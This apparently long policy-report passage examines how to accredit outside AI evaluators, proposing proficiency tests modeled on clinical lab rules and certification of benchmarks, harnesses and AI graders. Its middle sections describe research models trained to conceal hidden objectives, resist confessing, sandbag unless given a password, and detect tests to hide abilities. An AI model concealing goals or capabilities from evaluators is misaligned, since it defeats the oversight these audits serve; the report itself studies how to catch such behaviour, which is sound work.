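The frameworks could indirectly give a certificate force. Developers must describe in them how they use third-party evaluators, and Illinois requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a developer promised to use only accredited evaluators, the annual auditor could check whether it did. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue just over the threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so bad publicity from the published audit summary may matter more than the fine.

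A developer can also comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois requirements if the state designates it as substantially equivalent. It would therefore be wise to design an accreditation for the Illinois market so that it also works under a federal system.

### Other possible hooks

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but neither requires an audit or sets qualifications for the third parties. A New York bill from May 2026, which Smith Moses' *Require AI Safety Audits* (2026) reproduces, would add third-party verification of developers' compliance.

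A state register might check little about the auditors it lists. Under a California bill from the 2025–2026 session, an auditor would enroll by submitting its qualifications, any accreditations it wanted to list, a description of at most 200 words and a document explaining its procedures, according to the text on LegiPlex. Buyers could use such a register to find auditors, but not to tell whether their results were accurate.

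The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks for independent outside evaluations of the riskiest models, with exceptions, and for evaluators with relevant expertise and good information security. Charnock and colleagues point out that it also calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. A recognized certificate could help settle who counts as qualified, but a qualified evaluator with poor access would still produce weak results.

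Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The proposal includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and government power to block risky training. If evaluators' findings could lead the government to stop a training run, a wrong result would have serious consequences, whether it stopped safe training or let dangerous training continue. The law would need to define clearly who is a qualified evaluator, and accreditation would be an obvious way to do that.

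Public procurement may be the quickest route, because agencies can often set conditions for their suppliers without waiting for a new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in government purchasing, with especially strong ones for health and defense. Medicare approval has a similar effect on clinical laboratories. But a buyer's conditions apply only to what it buys, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months before offering anything for sale.

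| Hook | Status | Who may do the testing or audit |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Begins in 2028 | A competent auditor with no financial interest in the developer |
| California and New York frameworks | California in force; New York from 2027 | Whoever the developer chooses |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Qualified independent evaluators |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | A future law would have to define this |
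| Public procurement | Available to any agency with the power to set conditions | Whoever the buyer accepts |

### The case for accreditation

Buyers have trouble telling good evaluators from bad ones. Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", and named accreditation as the first piece of infrastructure to build. Large companies that need an evaluator call one of a few well-known ones. If evaluators use different methods and definitions of success, nobody can compare their results.

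Accreditation would also let someone other than the client punish bad work. A developer has little reason to drop an evaluator that misses problems, since a reassuring report helps the developer release its model. An accreditor could withdraw the evaluator's certificate if it had a way to discover the missed problems.

### Are standards premature?

The science of AI testing is arguably too young to standardize. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) called the first of its kind. NIST was still collecting comments on its own evaluation framework in August, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). An accreditor that required today's methods could make evaluators keep using them after better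 ones appeared.

The clinical record suggests that revising standards too slowly is a bigger danger than starting early. NGSP began with a loose limit and kept tightening it, while many federal PT limits went unchanged for decades. Singapore's program requires firms to renew every year, partly so that it can update its standards. Chowdhury suggests specifying what an evaluation should accomplish instead of which test to run. This would also leave room for new methods.

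This reply works only if the accreditor can tell whether an evaluation achieved its goals. If it can't, it will probably check documents and credentials instead, and the critics' objection will be largely right. A graded test could avoid this problem by judging evaluators on their results and letting them choose their methods, if someone can supply models with known answers.

### Would small evaluators be shut out?

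Accreditation takes time and money, and some current conditions favor established companies. CREST's requirement for a second accreditation suits cybersecurity firms but may deter a small group of AI researchers. Singapore's program charges no fees, but an applicant must offer testing as a business, show that its finances are sustainable and commit to business activity in Singapore. A university laboratory or a nonprofit that depends on grants could struggle to qualify, even if its tests are good.

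Strict independence rules could also exclude many experts. Brundage and colleagues note that many people with the right skills own shares in frontier AI companies. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. They also suggest that small specialists could work as subcontractors under a lead auditor, who would remain responsible for the whole audit.

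Accreditation could also help small evaluators. A good but unknown firm currently has no easy way to compete with the few firms that every large company hires. Certificates for a single type of test would let it prove itself in only one area, such as biological risks. CLIA also certifies laboratories by specialty, and doctors' offices with small laboratories have operated under it for decades. Financial requirements are harder to justify, because an evaluator's bank balance is weak evidence of whether it can detect a dangerous capability.

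### Could large developers capture the system?

The risk of capture is serious because the same few companies build the models, buy the evaluations and have much of the expertise. According to Chee, IMDA consulted Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others, on its latest guide to testing AI agents. Similarly, manufacturers' representatives sit on NGSP's committee, which has tightened the limit manufacturers must meet but has been slower to stop them from choosing which lots are tested.

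Large developers could also support regulation because smaller rivals would find it harder to afford to comply with. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is less persuasive against the Illinois audit, which applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The charge would be stronger if developers could decide which evaluators were certified, since they could then exclude their toughest critics.

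Developers already have much of this influence without accreditation, because they negotiate each evaluator's contract separately and often in secret. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, a public record of conflicts of interest, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These measures would help, as would government approval of the accreditor's standards and funding that developers don't control. But even a fully independent accreditor could not protect evaluators from a developer that refused access to anyone whose last report it disliked.

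## Using proficiency tests to accredit AI evaluators

Existing accreditation schemes for AI testers check credentials, methods and independence. A scheme modeled on CLIA would also check whether evaluators get the right answer, and this already looks possible for some kinds of testing. Researchers have trained hidden properties into models and asked other people to find them, so the researchers know the right answer. A capability score, such as the share of practice networks a model can break into, is much harder to grade because it depends partly on the evaluator.

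A proficiency test for evaluators would need the same five parts as one for laboratories.

| Part | HbA1c under CLIA | A possible version for AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Five blood samples | Five or more reference models, each with a property that the PT program knows in advance |
| Target value | A reference method's result or an average of participants | The planted property, or the score a model gets at its full ability |
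| Acceptance limit | 8 percent either way | The right property, or a score close enough to the target |
| Pass mark | Four of five | Four of five, or the same share of a larger set |
| Consequence | Training, then loss of the right to run that test | Retraining, then loss of accreditation for that risk area |

### Models with planted properties

In 2025 Anthropic ran an "auditing game" with a model that its researchers had trained to game its own reward system and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. This shows that skilled people can find a planted property. But a test with only one model can't distinguish good teams from lucky ones, which is also why CLIA requires five samples.

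AuditBench is much closer to a set of PT samples. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. One version has a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The team planted each behavior in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that describe the behavior. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, for 56 models in all.

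The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model at length and then made 10 guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 percent with its best tool, which has a second AI model write many text fragments for the model under test to continue outside the usual chat format. The training method made a bigger difference. Averaged across the tools, the agent found 51.3 percent of behaviors in the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2 percent in the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and had the more effective training against confessing.

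If each of the five models in a PT event were an independent trial, an agent with a 51.3 percent success rate would get at least four right in about 20 percent of events. With a 22.2 percent success rate, it would do so in about 1 percent. A PT program could therefore make the same evaluator about 20 times as likely to pass by choosing easier models.

Evaluators of frontier AI also need to detect sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, the researchers could measure each model's full ability and prove that the model was hiding it. The red team mixed these models with harmless ones, and a blue team of three or four people had to tell them apart.

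| Stage | What the blue team could do | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game, with simple models | Read transcripts and try different prompts | 40 person-hours | Missed one of the two sandbagging models |
| Final game, first phase | Also read the models' internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models right |
| Final game, second phase | Also train the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 models right |

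In the first phase, the blue team missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones, partly because the red team had given the harmless models odd habits such as overusing double negatives. The blue team therefore got one of the five models right, while tossing a coin for each would get 2.5 right on average. The same team would probably have scored well if all five models had been sandbagging, so a proficiency test has to include clean samples.

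Evaluators might still pass a reasonable test despite these results, because the red team was trying to win, whereas a PT program would choose models that competent evaluators can usually classify. CMS likewise looked for acceptance limits that nearly all laboratories could meet. But passing a test on easy models would be weak evidence that an evaluator could catch a model whose developer had trained it to deceive, so a certificate should state how hard the test models were to classify.

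### Does finding a planted property predict finding a natural one?

No one seems to have shown that an evaluator's success at finding planted faults in a reference model predicts success at finding faults that nobody planted. Processed blood samples raise a similar problem when they aren't commutable with patients' blood. A reference model would be commutable if each testing method worked as well on it as on a model with an unplanted fault.

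Planted properties may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from a password-locked model than from one that sandbags because of its own goals.

But planted properties can also be harder to find. A model that sandbags without being trained to may write out its reasoning, which an evaluator can read. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained the behavior in directly, so there was no such reasoning to read.

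AuditBench gives some evidence that reference models are not all commutable. Tools that read a model's internal activity raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. An evaluator that relied on the tools would therefore rank higher or lower depending on which kind of model the test used. The safest design is to include models trained by different methods in each testing event.

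A PT program could also test commutability directly. Developers sometimes discover an unplanned fault in a model before release and fix it. If they gave the faulty version to the program, evaluators could look for both planted and natural faults, and the program could check whether the same evaluators did well on both. Until a program does this, a good PT result is evidence that an evaluator can find planted faults, but not necessarily natural ones.

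Even a good proficiency test result wouldn't make an evaluator's reports a guarantee of safety. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the science as too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. Accreditation would only show how often the evaluator is right about models for which the correct answers are already known.

### What happened when institutes tested the same model

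If capable evaluators get different results when testing the same model, at least some of them are wrong or measuring different things. Three joint exercises by the international network of government AI institutes show how this happens.

The US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the first in late 2024, testing Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the model's scores from each institute on school math problems and on a reading comprehension test that included questions the text didn't answer.

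| Institute | Math problems, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the math problems, the institutes' first results differed by up to 6.5 percentage points. The institutes shared their code and transcripts, and traced the gap to how their software read the model's answers and how much text it let the model write. Singapore then corrected its figure, which lowered the model's apparent error rate from 10.1 percent to 3.8 percent and narrowed the range to 1.6 points.

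The 9.4-point gap in reading comprehension had a different cause, and debugging could not remove it. The US institute spent more time improving its prompts and had the model reason step by step, while the other two gave basic instructions. All three measured the model competently, but the US institute measured what the model could do with more help.

The second exercise, in February 2025, compared how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. For its cybersecurity part, the UK and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks, according to Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). Each body then varied different settings,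 so the results are better evidence about the settings than about the evaluators.

Most of the settings made little difference. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect on success, and raising an agent's text limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely helped. The choice of benchmark mattered most. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

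The two accounts of the exercise also differ on the effect of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues report that higher temperatures hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F. UK AISI's summary reports the reverse, so one of the two accounts has probably swapped the labels. A PT program for evaluators should expect some transcription errors, as on CAP's HbA1c survey. It should grade the report that a client would receive, since raw data would not reveal such a mistake.

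### The target value for a capability score

As with the 40 practice networks, a low capability score may come from a weak evaluator instead of a weak model. Evaluators have no universally accepted reference method for elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities.

There may be too few evaluators to use the participants' average result as a substitute. CLIA normally requires at least 10 laboratories for a peer-group average. The network of government institutes has only 10 members, and three of them ran the model in the first exercise. Companies and nonprofits would add to the number, but not every evaluator covers every risk.

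Grading against an average would also penalize good elicitation. The three reading scores average 77.8. If evaluators had to score within 5 percent of that, Singapore would pass, but the UK and the US would fail, even though the US elicited the best performance from the model. On the math problems, the first three results average 93.7. Singapore's faulty 89.9 is 4.1 percent below that, so it would have passed.

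For some samples, Taylor and colleagues' password gives the program a better target. Suppose a reference model scores 60 percent on a test with the password and 40 percent without it. The program keeps the password secret and asks evaluators to find out what the model can do. An evaluator that reports 57 percent has found most of the hidden ability, while one that reports 41 percent has missed nearly all of it.

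This target has two weaknesses. Training a locked model on a single correct demonstration restored its full performance, so the sample may mainly test whether the evaluator is allowed to train the model and thinks of doing so. Training also sometimes raised the scores of harmless models, so the score with the password isn't necessarily the highest a model can achieve.

For ordinary models, the program could set the target at the highest verified score from a few strong evaluators, who would work on the model for longer than a normal evaluation allows. This method suits dangerous capabilities because one genuine success shows that the model has the ability, however many other attempts fail. The program would have to raise the target if a participant did better, which would be awkward if it had already issued grades.

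High scores need checking because elicitation can also overstate ability. If an evaluator tunes its prompts on the tasks used for the final score, the prompts may work only for those tasks. The NAAIMES network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. With 40 practice networks, that would leave 8 to 12 for the score, each worth 8 to 12 percentage points. A PT program could avoid this by supplying separate tasks for tuning.

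Models can also cheat by finding the answers online or in files left in the test environment. NAAIMES recommends scanning transcripts for this. A program could include a task with a known loophole and mark down any evaluator that counted a model's use of the loophole as a success.

### How close a score has to be

The acceptance limit can't be tighter than chance variation. In the third exercise, results on about half of the tasks in one benchmark varied between attempts with the same model and settings.

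Suppose a test has 40 tasks. A model always gets the same result on half of them and has a 50 percent chance of success on each of the other 20. If an evaluator tries each task once, the standard deviation of the number of successes is √(20 × 0.25), or 2.24 tasks, which is 5.6 percentage points. Two flawless evaluators could easily report scores 10 points apart. With five attempts at each task, the standard deviation falls to 2.5 points. Seah and colleagues found that going from five attempts to 10 barely reduced the uncertainty.

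A limit of 5 points below the target would therefore be reasonable if the program required five attempts, but unfair if it allowed only one. The limit should be a fixed number of points rather than a percentage, since 5 percent of a target score of 10 is only half a point. For dangerous capabilities, a result that is too low is usually the more serious error, because it could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards. A program could fail an evaluator for a score 5 points too low but only require an explanation for one 5 points too high.

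### Grading finished transcripts

A program can cheaply test one part of an evaluator's work by sending every participant the same transcripts of AI agents and asking which ones show unsafe behavior. This resembles the federal slide test for Pap smears.

Many evaluators use an AI model for this grading, and the third exercise suggests that its grades need checking. Seah and colleagues compared two judge models with human graders in nine languages. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. According to UK AISI, disagreement averaged about 23 and 28 percent, so both judges would fall short of CLIA's 80 percent mark. In most languages, the judges were more lenient than the humans. For example, if an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, humans counted it as a failure, but some judges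 passed it.

Human graders also disagreed with each other, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. CLIA's rule for tests with a yes or no answer would help. A program would ask at least 10 referees to grade each transcript and use only transcripts on which at least 80 percent of them agreed. But this would remove the hard cases, where an evaluator's judgment matters most.

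### Five models, four right answers

CLIA's pass mark of four out of five would be a natural starting point for evaluators. Suppose an evaluator classifies each reference model correctly 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. Its chance of passing is:

P(pass) = 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.590 + 0.328 = 0.919

A mediocre evaluator that is right 70 percent of the time passes about 53 percent of events by the same formula (0.168 + 0.360 = 0.528), while a good one passes about 92 percent. One event is therefore not enough to distinguish them reliably. Even an evaluator that guesses yes or no at random passes 19 percent of the time.

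More samples help, whether in one large event or several small ones. The last two rows of the table apply CLIA's rule on unsuccessful performance (two failures out of three).

| Design | Models needed | Right 90% of the time | Right 70% of the time | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One event, 4 of 5 | 5 | 92% | 53% | 19% |
| One event, 8 of 10 | 10 | 93% | 38% | 5% |
| One event, 16 of 20 | 20 | 96% | 24% | Under 1% |
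| Three events of 5, never unsuccessful | 15 | 98% | 54% | 9% |
| Six events of 5, never unsuccessful | 30 | 95% | 24% | Under 1% |

One event with 20 models separates the evaluators about as well as six events with five models each, which use 30 models in total. Small events lose information because a narrow pass counts the same as a perfect score. But repeated small events can reveal a decline in an evaluator's performance, for example after its best staff leave.

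Adding more samples helps less if an evaluator's errors are related. If all 20 models came from the same training method and the evaluator's tools failed on that method, the evaluator could get all 20 wrong. This is another reason to include models from different training methods.

The program also has to choose how many models in each event have a planted property. If only one of five had one, an evaluator could report "nothing found" every time, get four right and pass. An evaluator that always reported a planted property would pass if four models had one. With two or three such models in each event, an evaluator that gave the same answer every time would get at most three right.

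Asking evaluators to name the property makes guessing much harder, provided they can't submit a long list. The AuditBench agent's 10 guesses would be too many, because a developer can't do much with a report of 10 accusations when at most one is true. Taylor and colleagues set a more demanding standard. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 percent to every sandbagging model and at most 50 percent to every harmless one, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

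### What the samples would cost

The blue team spent 240 person-hours on its five models over both phases, or 48 hours per model. At that rate, one event with 20 models would take 960 hours, about six months of full-time work for one person. Three events a year with five models each would take 720 hours. These figures cover a single risk area, so an evaluator seeking accreditation in three would have to do three times the work. By comparison, a laboratory can run five HbA1c samples alongside its patients' blood with little extra effort.

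UK AISI estimated in an early post that light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report, while the most intensive testing takes several weeks. Because automated testing takes less time, a program could give evaluators 20 models for automated testing every year and a smaller set for expert investigation every two years. It should specify the time allowed, since an evaluator that spends a month on a reference model but three days on a client's hasn't shown how well it does its normal work.

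The program would also have to pay someone to make the models. AuditBench suggests that the cost is manageable, because most of the process is automated and one behavior can be used to make several versions. Every participant can test copies of the same model, so the cost per evaluator depends heavily on how many take part. With only 10 participants, fees might not cover the cost, and a government or a common fund might have to pay the rest.

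### Keeping the answers secret

An evaluator could keep a reference model and pass it on, whereas a laboratory uses up its blood samples. Sheshadri and colleagues released all 56 of their models, and Taylor and colleagues also released theirs. Evaluators can practice on these models, but a program can no longer use them for graded tests. Sheshadri and colleagues note that people can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so a PT program would need new models for every event.

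Evaluators could also tell each other the answers, which CLIA forbids laboratories to do. Unlike a PT program for blood tests, one for AI evaluators can easily give participants models that look alike but have different planted behaviors. An evaluator that copied another's answer would then report a behavior its own model didn't have, which would be strong evidence of cheating. The program could also ask for the full logs of each test, which NAAIMES recommends keeping, to check that the evaluator found the behavior itself.

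The program could also keep the models on a secure system. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that used cryptographically secure environments. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, took turns testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. A PT program could use a similar arrangement to let evaluators test reference models without copying them, while keeping their own tests private. But the system would also have to let evaluators train the models and read the models' internal activity, because those were among the blue team's more promising methods.

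### When the evaluator or the model recognizes the test

An evaluator that knows it is being tested can assign its best staff, as laboratories do with declared PT samples. Blind testing is the remedy in both cases. A developer could supply a reference model under the name of a real product, as part of an ordinary contract, and tell the evaluator only after it submits its report. The evaluator would recognize a reference model based on an old open model such as Llama 3.3, so the developer would have to alter one of its own recent models. The developer would also have to keep the answer from staff who deal with the evaluator.

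Disguised samples may matter more for evaluators than for laboratories, because an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may be tempted to soften a bad result. An evaluator that knows it is being tested gains by reporting every fault it finds. A disguised test shows better how it treats real clients, because the usual commercial pressure is also present.

The model being tested may also recognize the test, which a blood sample cannot do. In the third exercise, some agents seemed to realize that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity when asked to, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases in English with one model and five with the other. NAAIMES adds that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

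A program could build this problem into a sample by training a reference model to hide a dangerous ability whenever it detects signs of a test, such as invented company names or tools that don't work like the real ones. Only evaluators with realistic test environments would find the ability. The sample would measure realism only against the signs the reference model was trained to detect, and a frontier model might detect others.

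### What should happen after a failure

The penalty should apply to one risk area at a time, as CMS limits a laboratory's certificate for a single analyte. An evaluator that misses sandbagging may still be good at testing for cyber capabilities. AuditBench suggests that skill is fairly specific. When its agent had transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it detected a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but a concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The specialty endorsements that Brundage and colleagues propose would make narrow penalties possible.

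A workable sequence could look like this:

1. After one failed event, the evaluator finds the cause, retrains its staff or changes its methods, and documents what it did.
2. It takes an extra event within weeks. A laboratory usually waits about four months for the next one, by which time a developer could have released a new model.
3. If it fails again, the accreditor removes that risk area from its certificate and publishes the decision.
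4. The evaluator tells clients that received reports in that area since its last pass, and says which conclusions may be wrong.
5. To be reinstated, it passes a larger test on new models.

The fourth step matters more for AI evaluators than for most laboratories, because one evaluator's report may affect millions of a model's users. The clinical rules let CMS write to a laboratory's clients, but for AI evaluators this notice should be automatic.

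CLIA reinstates a laboratory after two consecutive passes. If evaluators had to pass two tests of five models each, an evaluator that was still right only 70 percent of the time would pass both 28 percent of the time, and one that had improved to 90 percent would pass both 84 percent of the time. A single test of 20 models would distinguish between them better, with pass rates of 24 and 96 percent, but would require twice as many models.

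Even where a law or contract requires accreditation, withdrawing it may be difficult. If only three evaluators are accredited to test for biological risks, removing one just before a major release could delay the release or overload the other two. The accreditor would be under pressure to accept a promise of improvement instead, as CMS often seems to have done with laboratories. Publishing every evaluator's scores would make that leniency easier to spot, and would let clients act on a failure even if the accreditor didn't.

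## Certifying the tools and suppliers behind AI evaluations

Proficiency testing cannot fix a faulty tool that every evaluator uses. In clinical testing, certifying the assay is the more direct remedy.

No single part of an AI evaluation corresponds to a laboratory assay, so a certificate could cover the benchmark, the harness or the automated grader, which often have different makers. Evaluators also depend on the developer for access to the model, and because access is not a product that can be certified, the developer needs a separate duty to provide it.

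### A benchmark that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones. It became a standard measure of models' programming ability.

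OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent).

| Flaw | Share of audited problems | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a detail that the description leaves out | 35.5% | 49 | The tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions |
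| Tests check features outside the description | 18.8% | 26 | The tests cover three bugs, but the description covers one |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | |

The 82 problems make up 16.4 percent of the set, and the true share may be higher because the audit left out 362 problems. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, up from 74.9 percent six months earlier, so the flawed tests may partly explain why progress seemed to be slowing.

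Another fault pushed scores up. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official fix for some problems, or details of their descriptions, which means they had seen those problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The benchmark could therefore understate one model's ability and overstate another's.

Comparing evaluators would not have revealed the flawed tests. Suppose ten evaluators test a model that can write a correct solution to 95 percent of the problems, but the flawed tests reject everything it submits for 82 of them. All ten will report about 79 percent, apart from chance variation. A PT program that graded them against their average would pass them all, just as peer-group grading hides the bias of an HbA1c analyzer. Adding more AI graders has a similar weakness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*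 (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repeated votes add little when the graders' errors are correlated.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 longer tasks, but withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of those tasks were broken too. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. In one of the repaired tasks, the tests required a program to remove ".app" from the end of a name, which the instructions did not mention. No system had solved the task until the instructions included this requirement, after which all five systems tested did. The best system now solves 99.4 percent of the repaired set.

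### How far the harness moves a score

The harness can also make a large difference to a model's score. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-Bench Pro with a standardized harness and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product.

Such gaps are hard to interpret because a model's score also changes when someone reruns the same test. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13 percent of the problems, and so did rerunning the same harness. Where the data allowed a limit to be set on the difference between two harnesses, that limit was 2 to 5 points.

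But some combinations of model and harness did much worse or better. With one model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two. Many of that model's responses hit the output limit, and OpenCode did not continue them. With a different model, OpenCode scored 14 points above another harness. Dan and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Scores for two of their three models varied by less than 2 points across three harnesses, while scores for the third varied by 7.5.

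Prompts can also matter. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's results on 15 customer-service tasks differed by four tasks depending on the harness's strategy setting, which includes whether the prompt contains worked examples. Each task was attempted only once, so chance alone could account for about two of the four.

These results make it difficult to certify a harness on its own. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed 22 benchmarks and measured how reliably each ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. For fixed pairs of model and harness, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99. For the underlying models, it was only 0.15 to 0.84. More tasks won't solve this problem, because even with unlimited tasks the reliability of a model ranking is at most:

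Reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + V(pairing)/*n*)

V(model) is the variance between models that persists whichever harness they run in. V(pairing) is the variance from some models suiting some harnesses better than others, and *n* is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one harness and 0.75 with three. A certificate should therefore name the models the maker has tested the harness with.

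### Token budgets and the ceiling on ability

The evaluator also decides how many tokens (fragments of words) a model may process before it has to stop. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising this budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. For cyber tasks, the institute measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. It estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models can complete 80 percent of the time from about 2 hours to 14.

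In the institutes' third joint exercise, by contrast, doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely helped, but that was a much smaller increase and involved only two open models. The institute found that newer models gain more from large budgets. In a separate study of simulated attacks on company networks and industrial systems, UK AISI found gains of up to 59 percent between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

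A low fixed token budget is still useful for comparing models. UK AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one study because, without it, models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate the length of task they could handle. The limit understated what the models could do, so a certified procedure could require results at a standard budget for comparison and at a much larger one for safety decisions.

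### Changing only the grader

Several studies have graded the same model answers again with a different AI model as the grader. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), switching graders lowered one model's score from 71.5 to 60.7 percent, although the ranking of the three models stayed the same. In *ARE-bench* (2026), one grader passed 82 percent of 9,874 checklist items and a second passed 88 percent. The second grader was the more lenient one in about nine out of ten disagreements.

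A stable ranking is enough to choose the best product, but a safety decision often depends on whether a score crosses a threshold. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 65 percent, the choice of grader in *SkillForgeBench* would have determined whether one model needed them. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) found that stronger models were generally stricter graders and advised against mixing scores from different graders in one leaderboard.

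The effect can also be tiny. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that when a second model regraded answers to 22 cybersecurity tasks, the two graders agreed on 99.6 percent of verdicts. At least some of these tasks required only a letter or a true-or-false answer, which leaves little room for judgment. Certifying graders would matter most for open-ended tasks.

A routine update can make an AI grader unreliable. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three models score the same research proposals. One new version gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, and 59 percent of the top-ranked group changed. It still wrote a sensible, specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations might have missed the problem. The same version could tell good from bad when it reviewed code, so a grader's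 certificate should name the type of task as well as the version.

### A certificate on the HbA1c pattern

A certificate for evaluation tools could copy the main parts of NGSP's. The numbers for AI tools below are illustrative.

| Part | HbA1c assay | Benchmark | Harness | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 40 patient samples | 100 random tasks with independently written solutions | Repeated runs of several fixed models on about 450 tasks | 200 answers on which human graders agree |
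| Permitted difference | 36 of 40 within 5% | Accepts at least 95 of 100 correct solutions | At most 5 points below the best verified score for each model | Agrees with humans on at least 90%, without leaning toward leniency |
| Named on the certificate | Lots tested | Version of tasks and tests | Version, settings, models and token budget | Version, prompt and type of task |

Checking that a benchmark's official solution passes the tests is not enough, because developers often write the tests to fit that solution. To check their repaired instructions, Dan and colleagues had an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official solution write a new solution. They went ahead with the repair only if that new solution passed.

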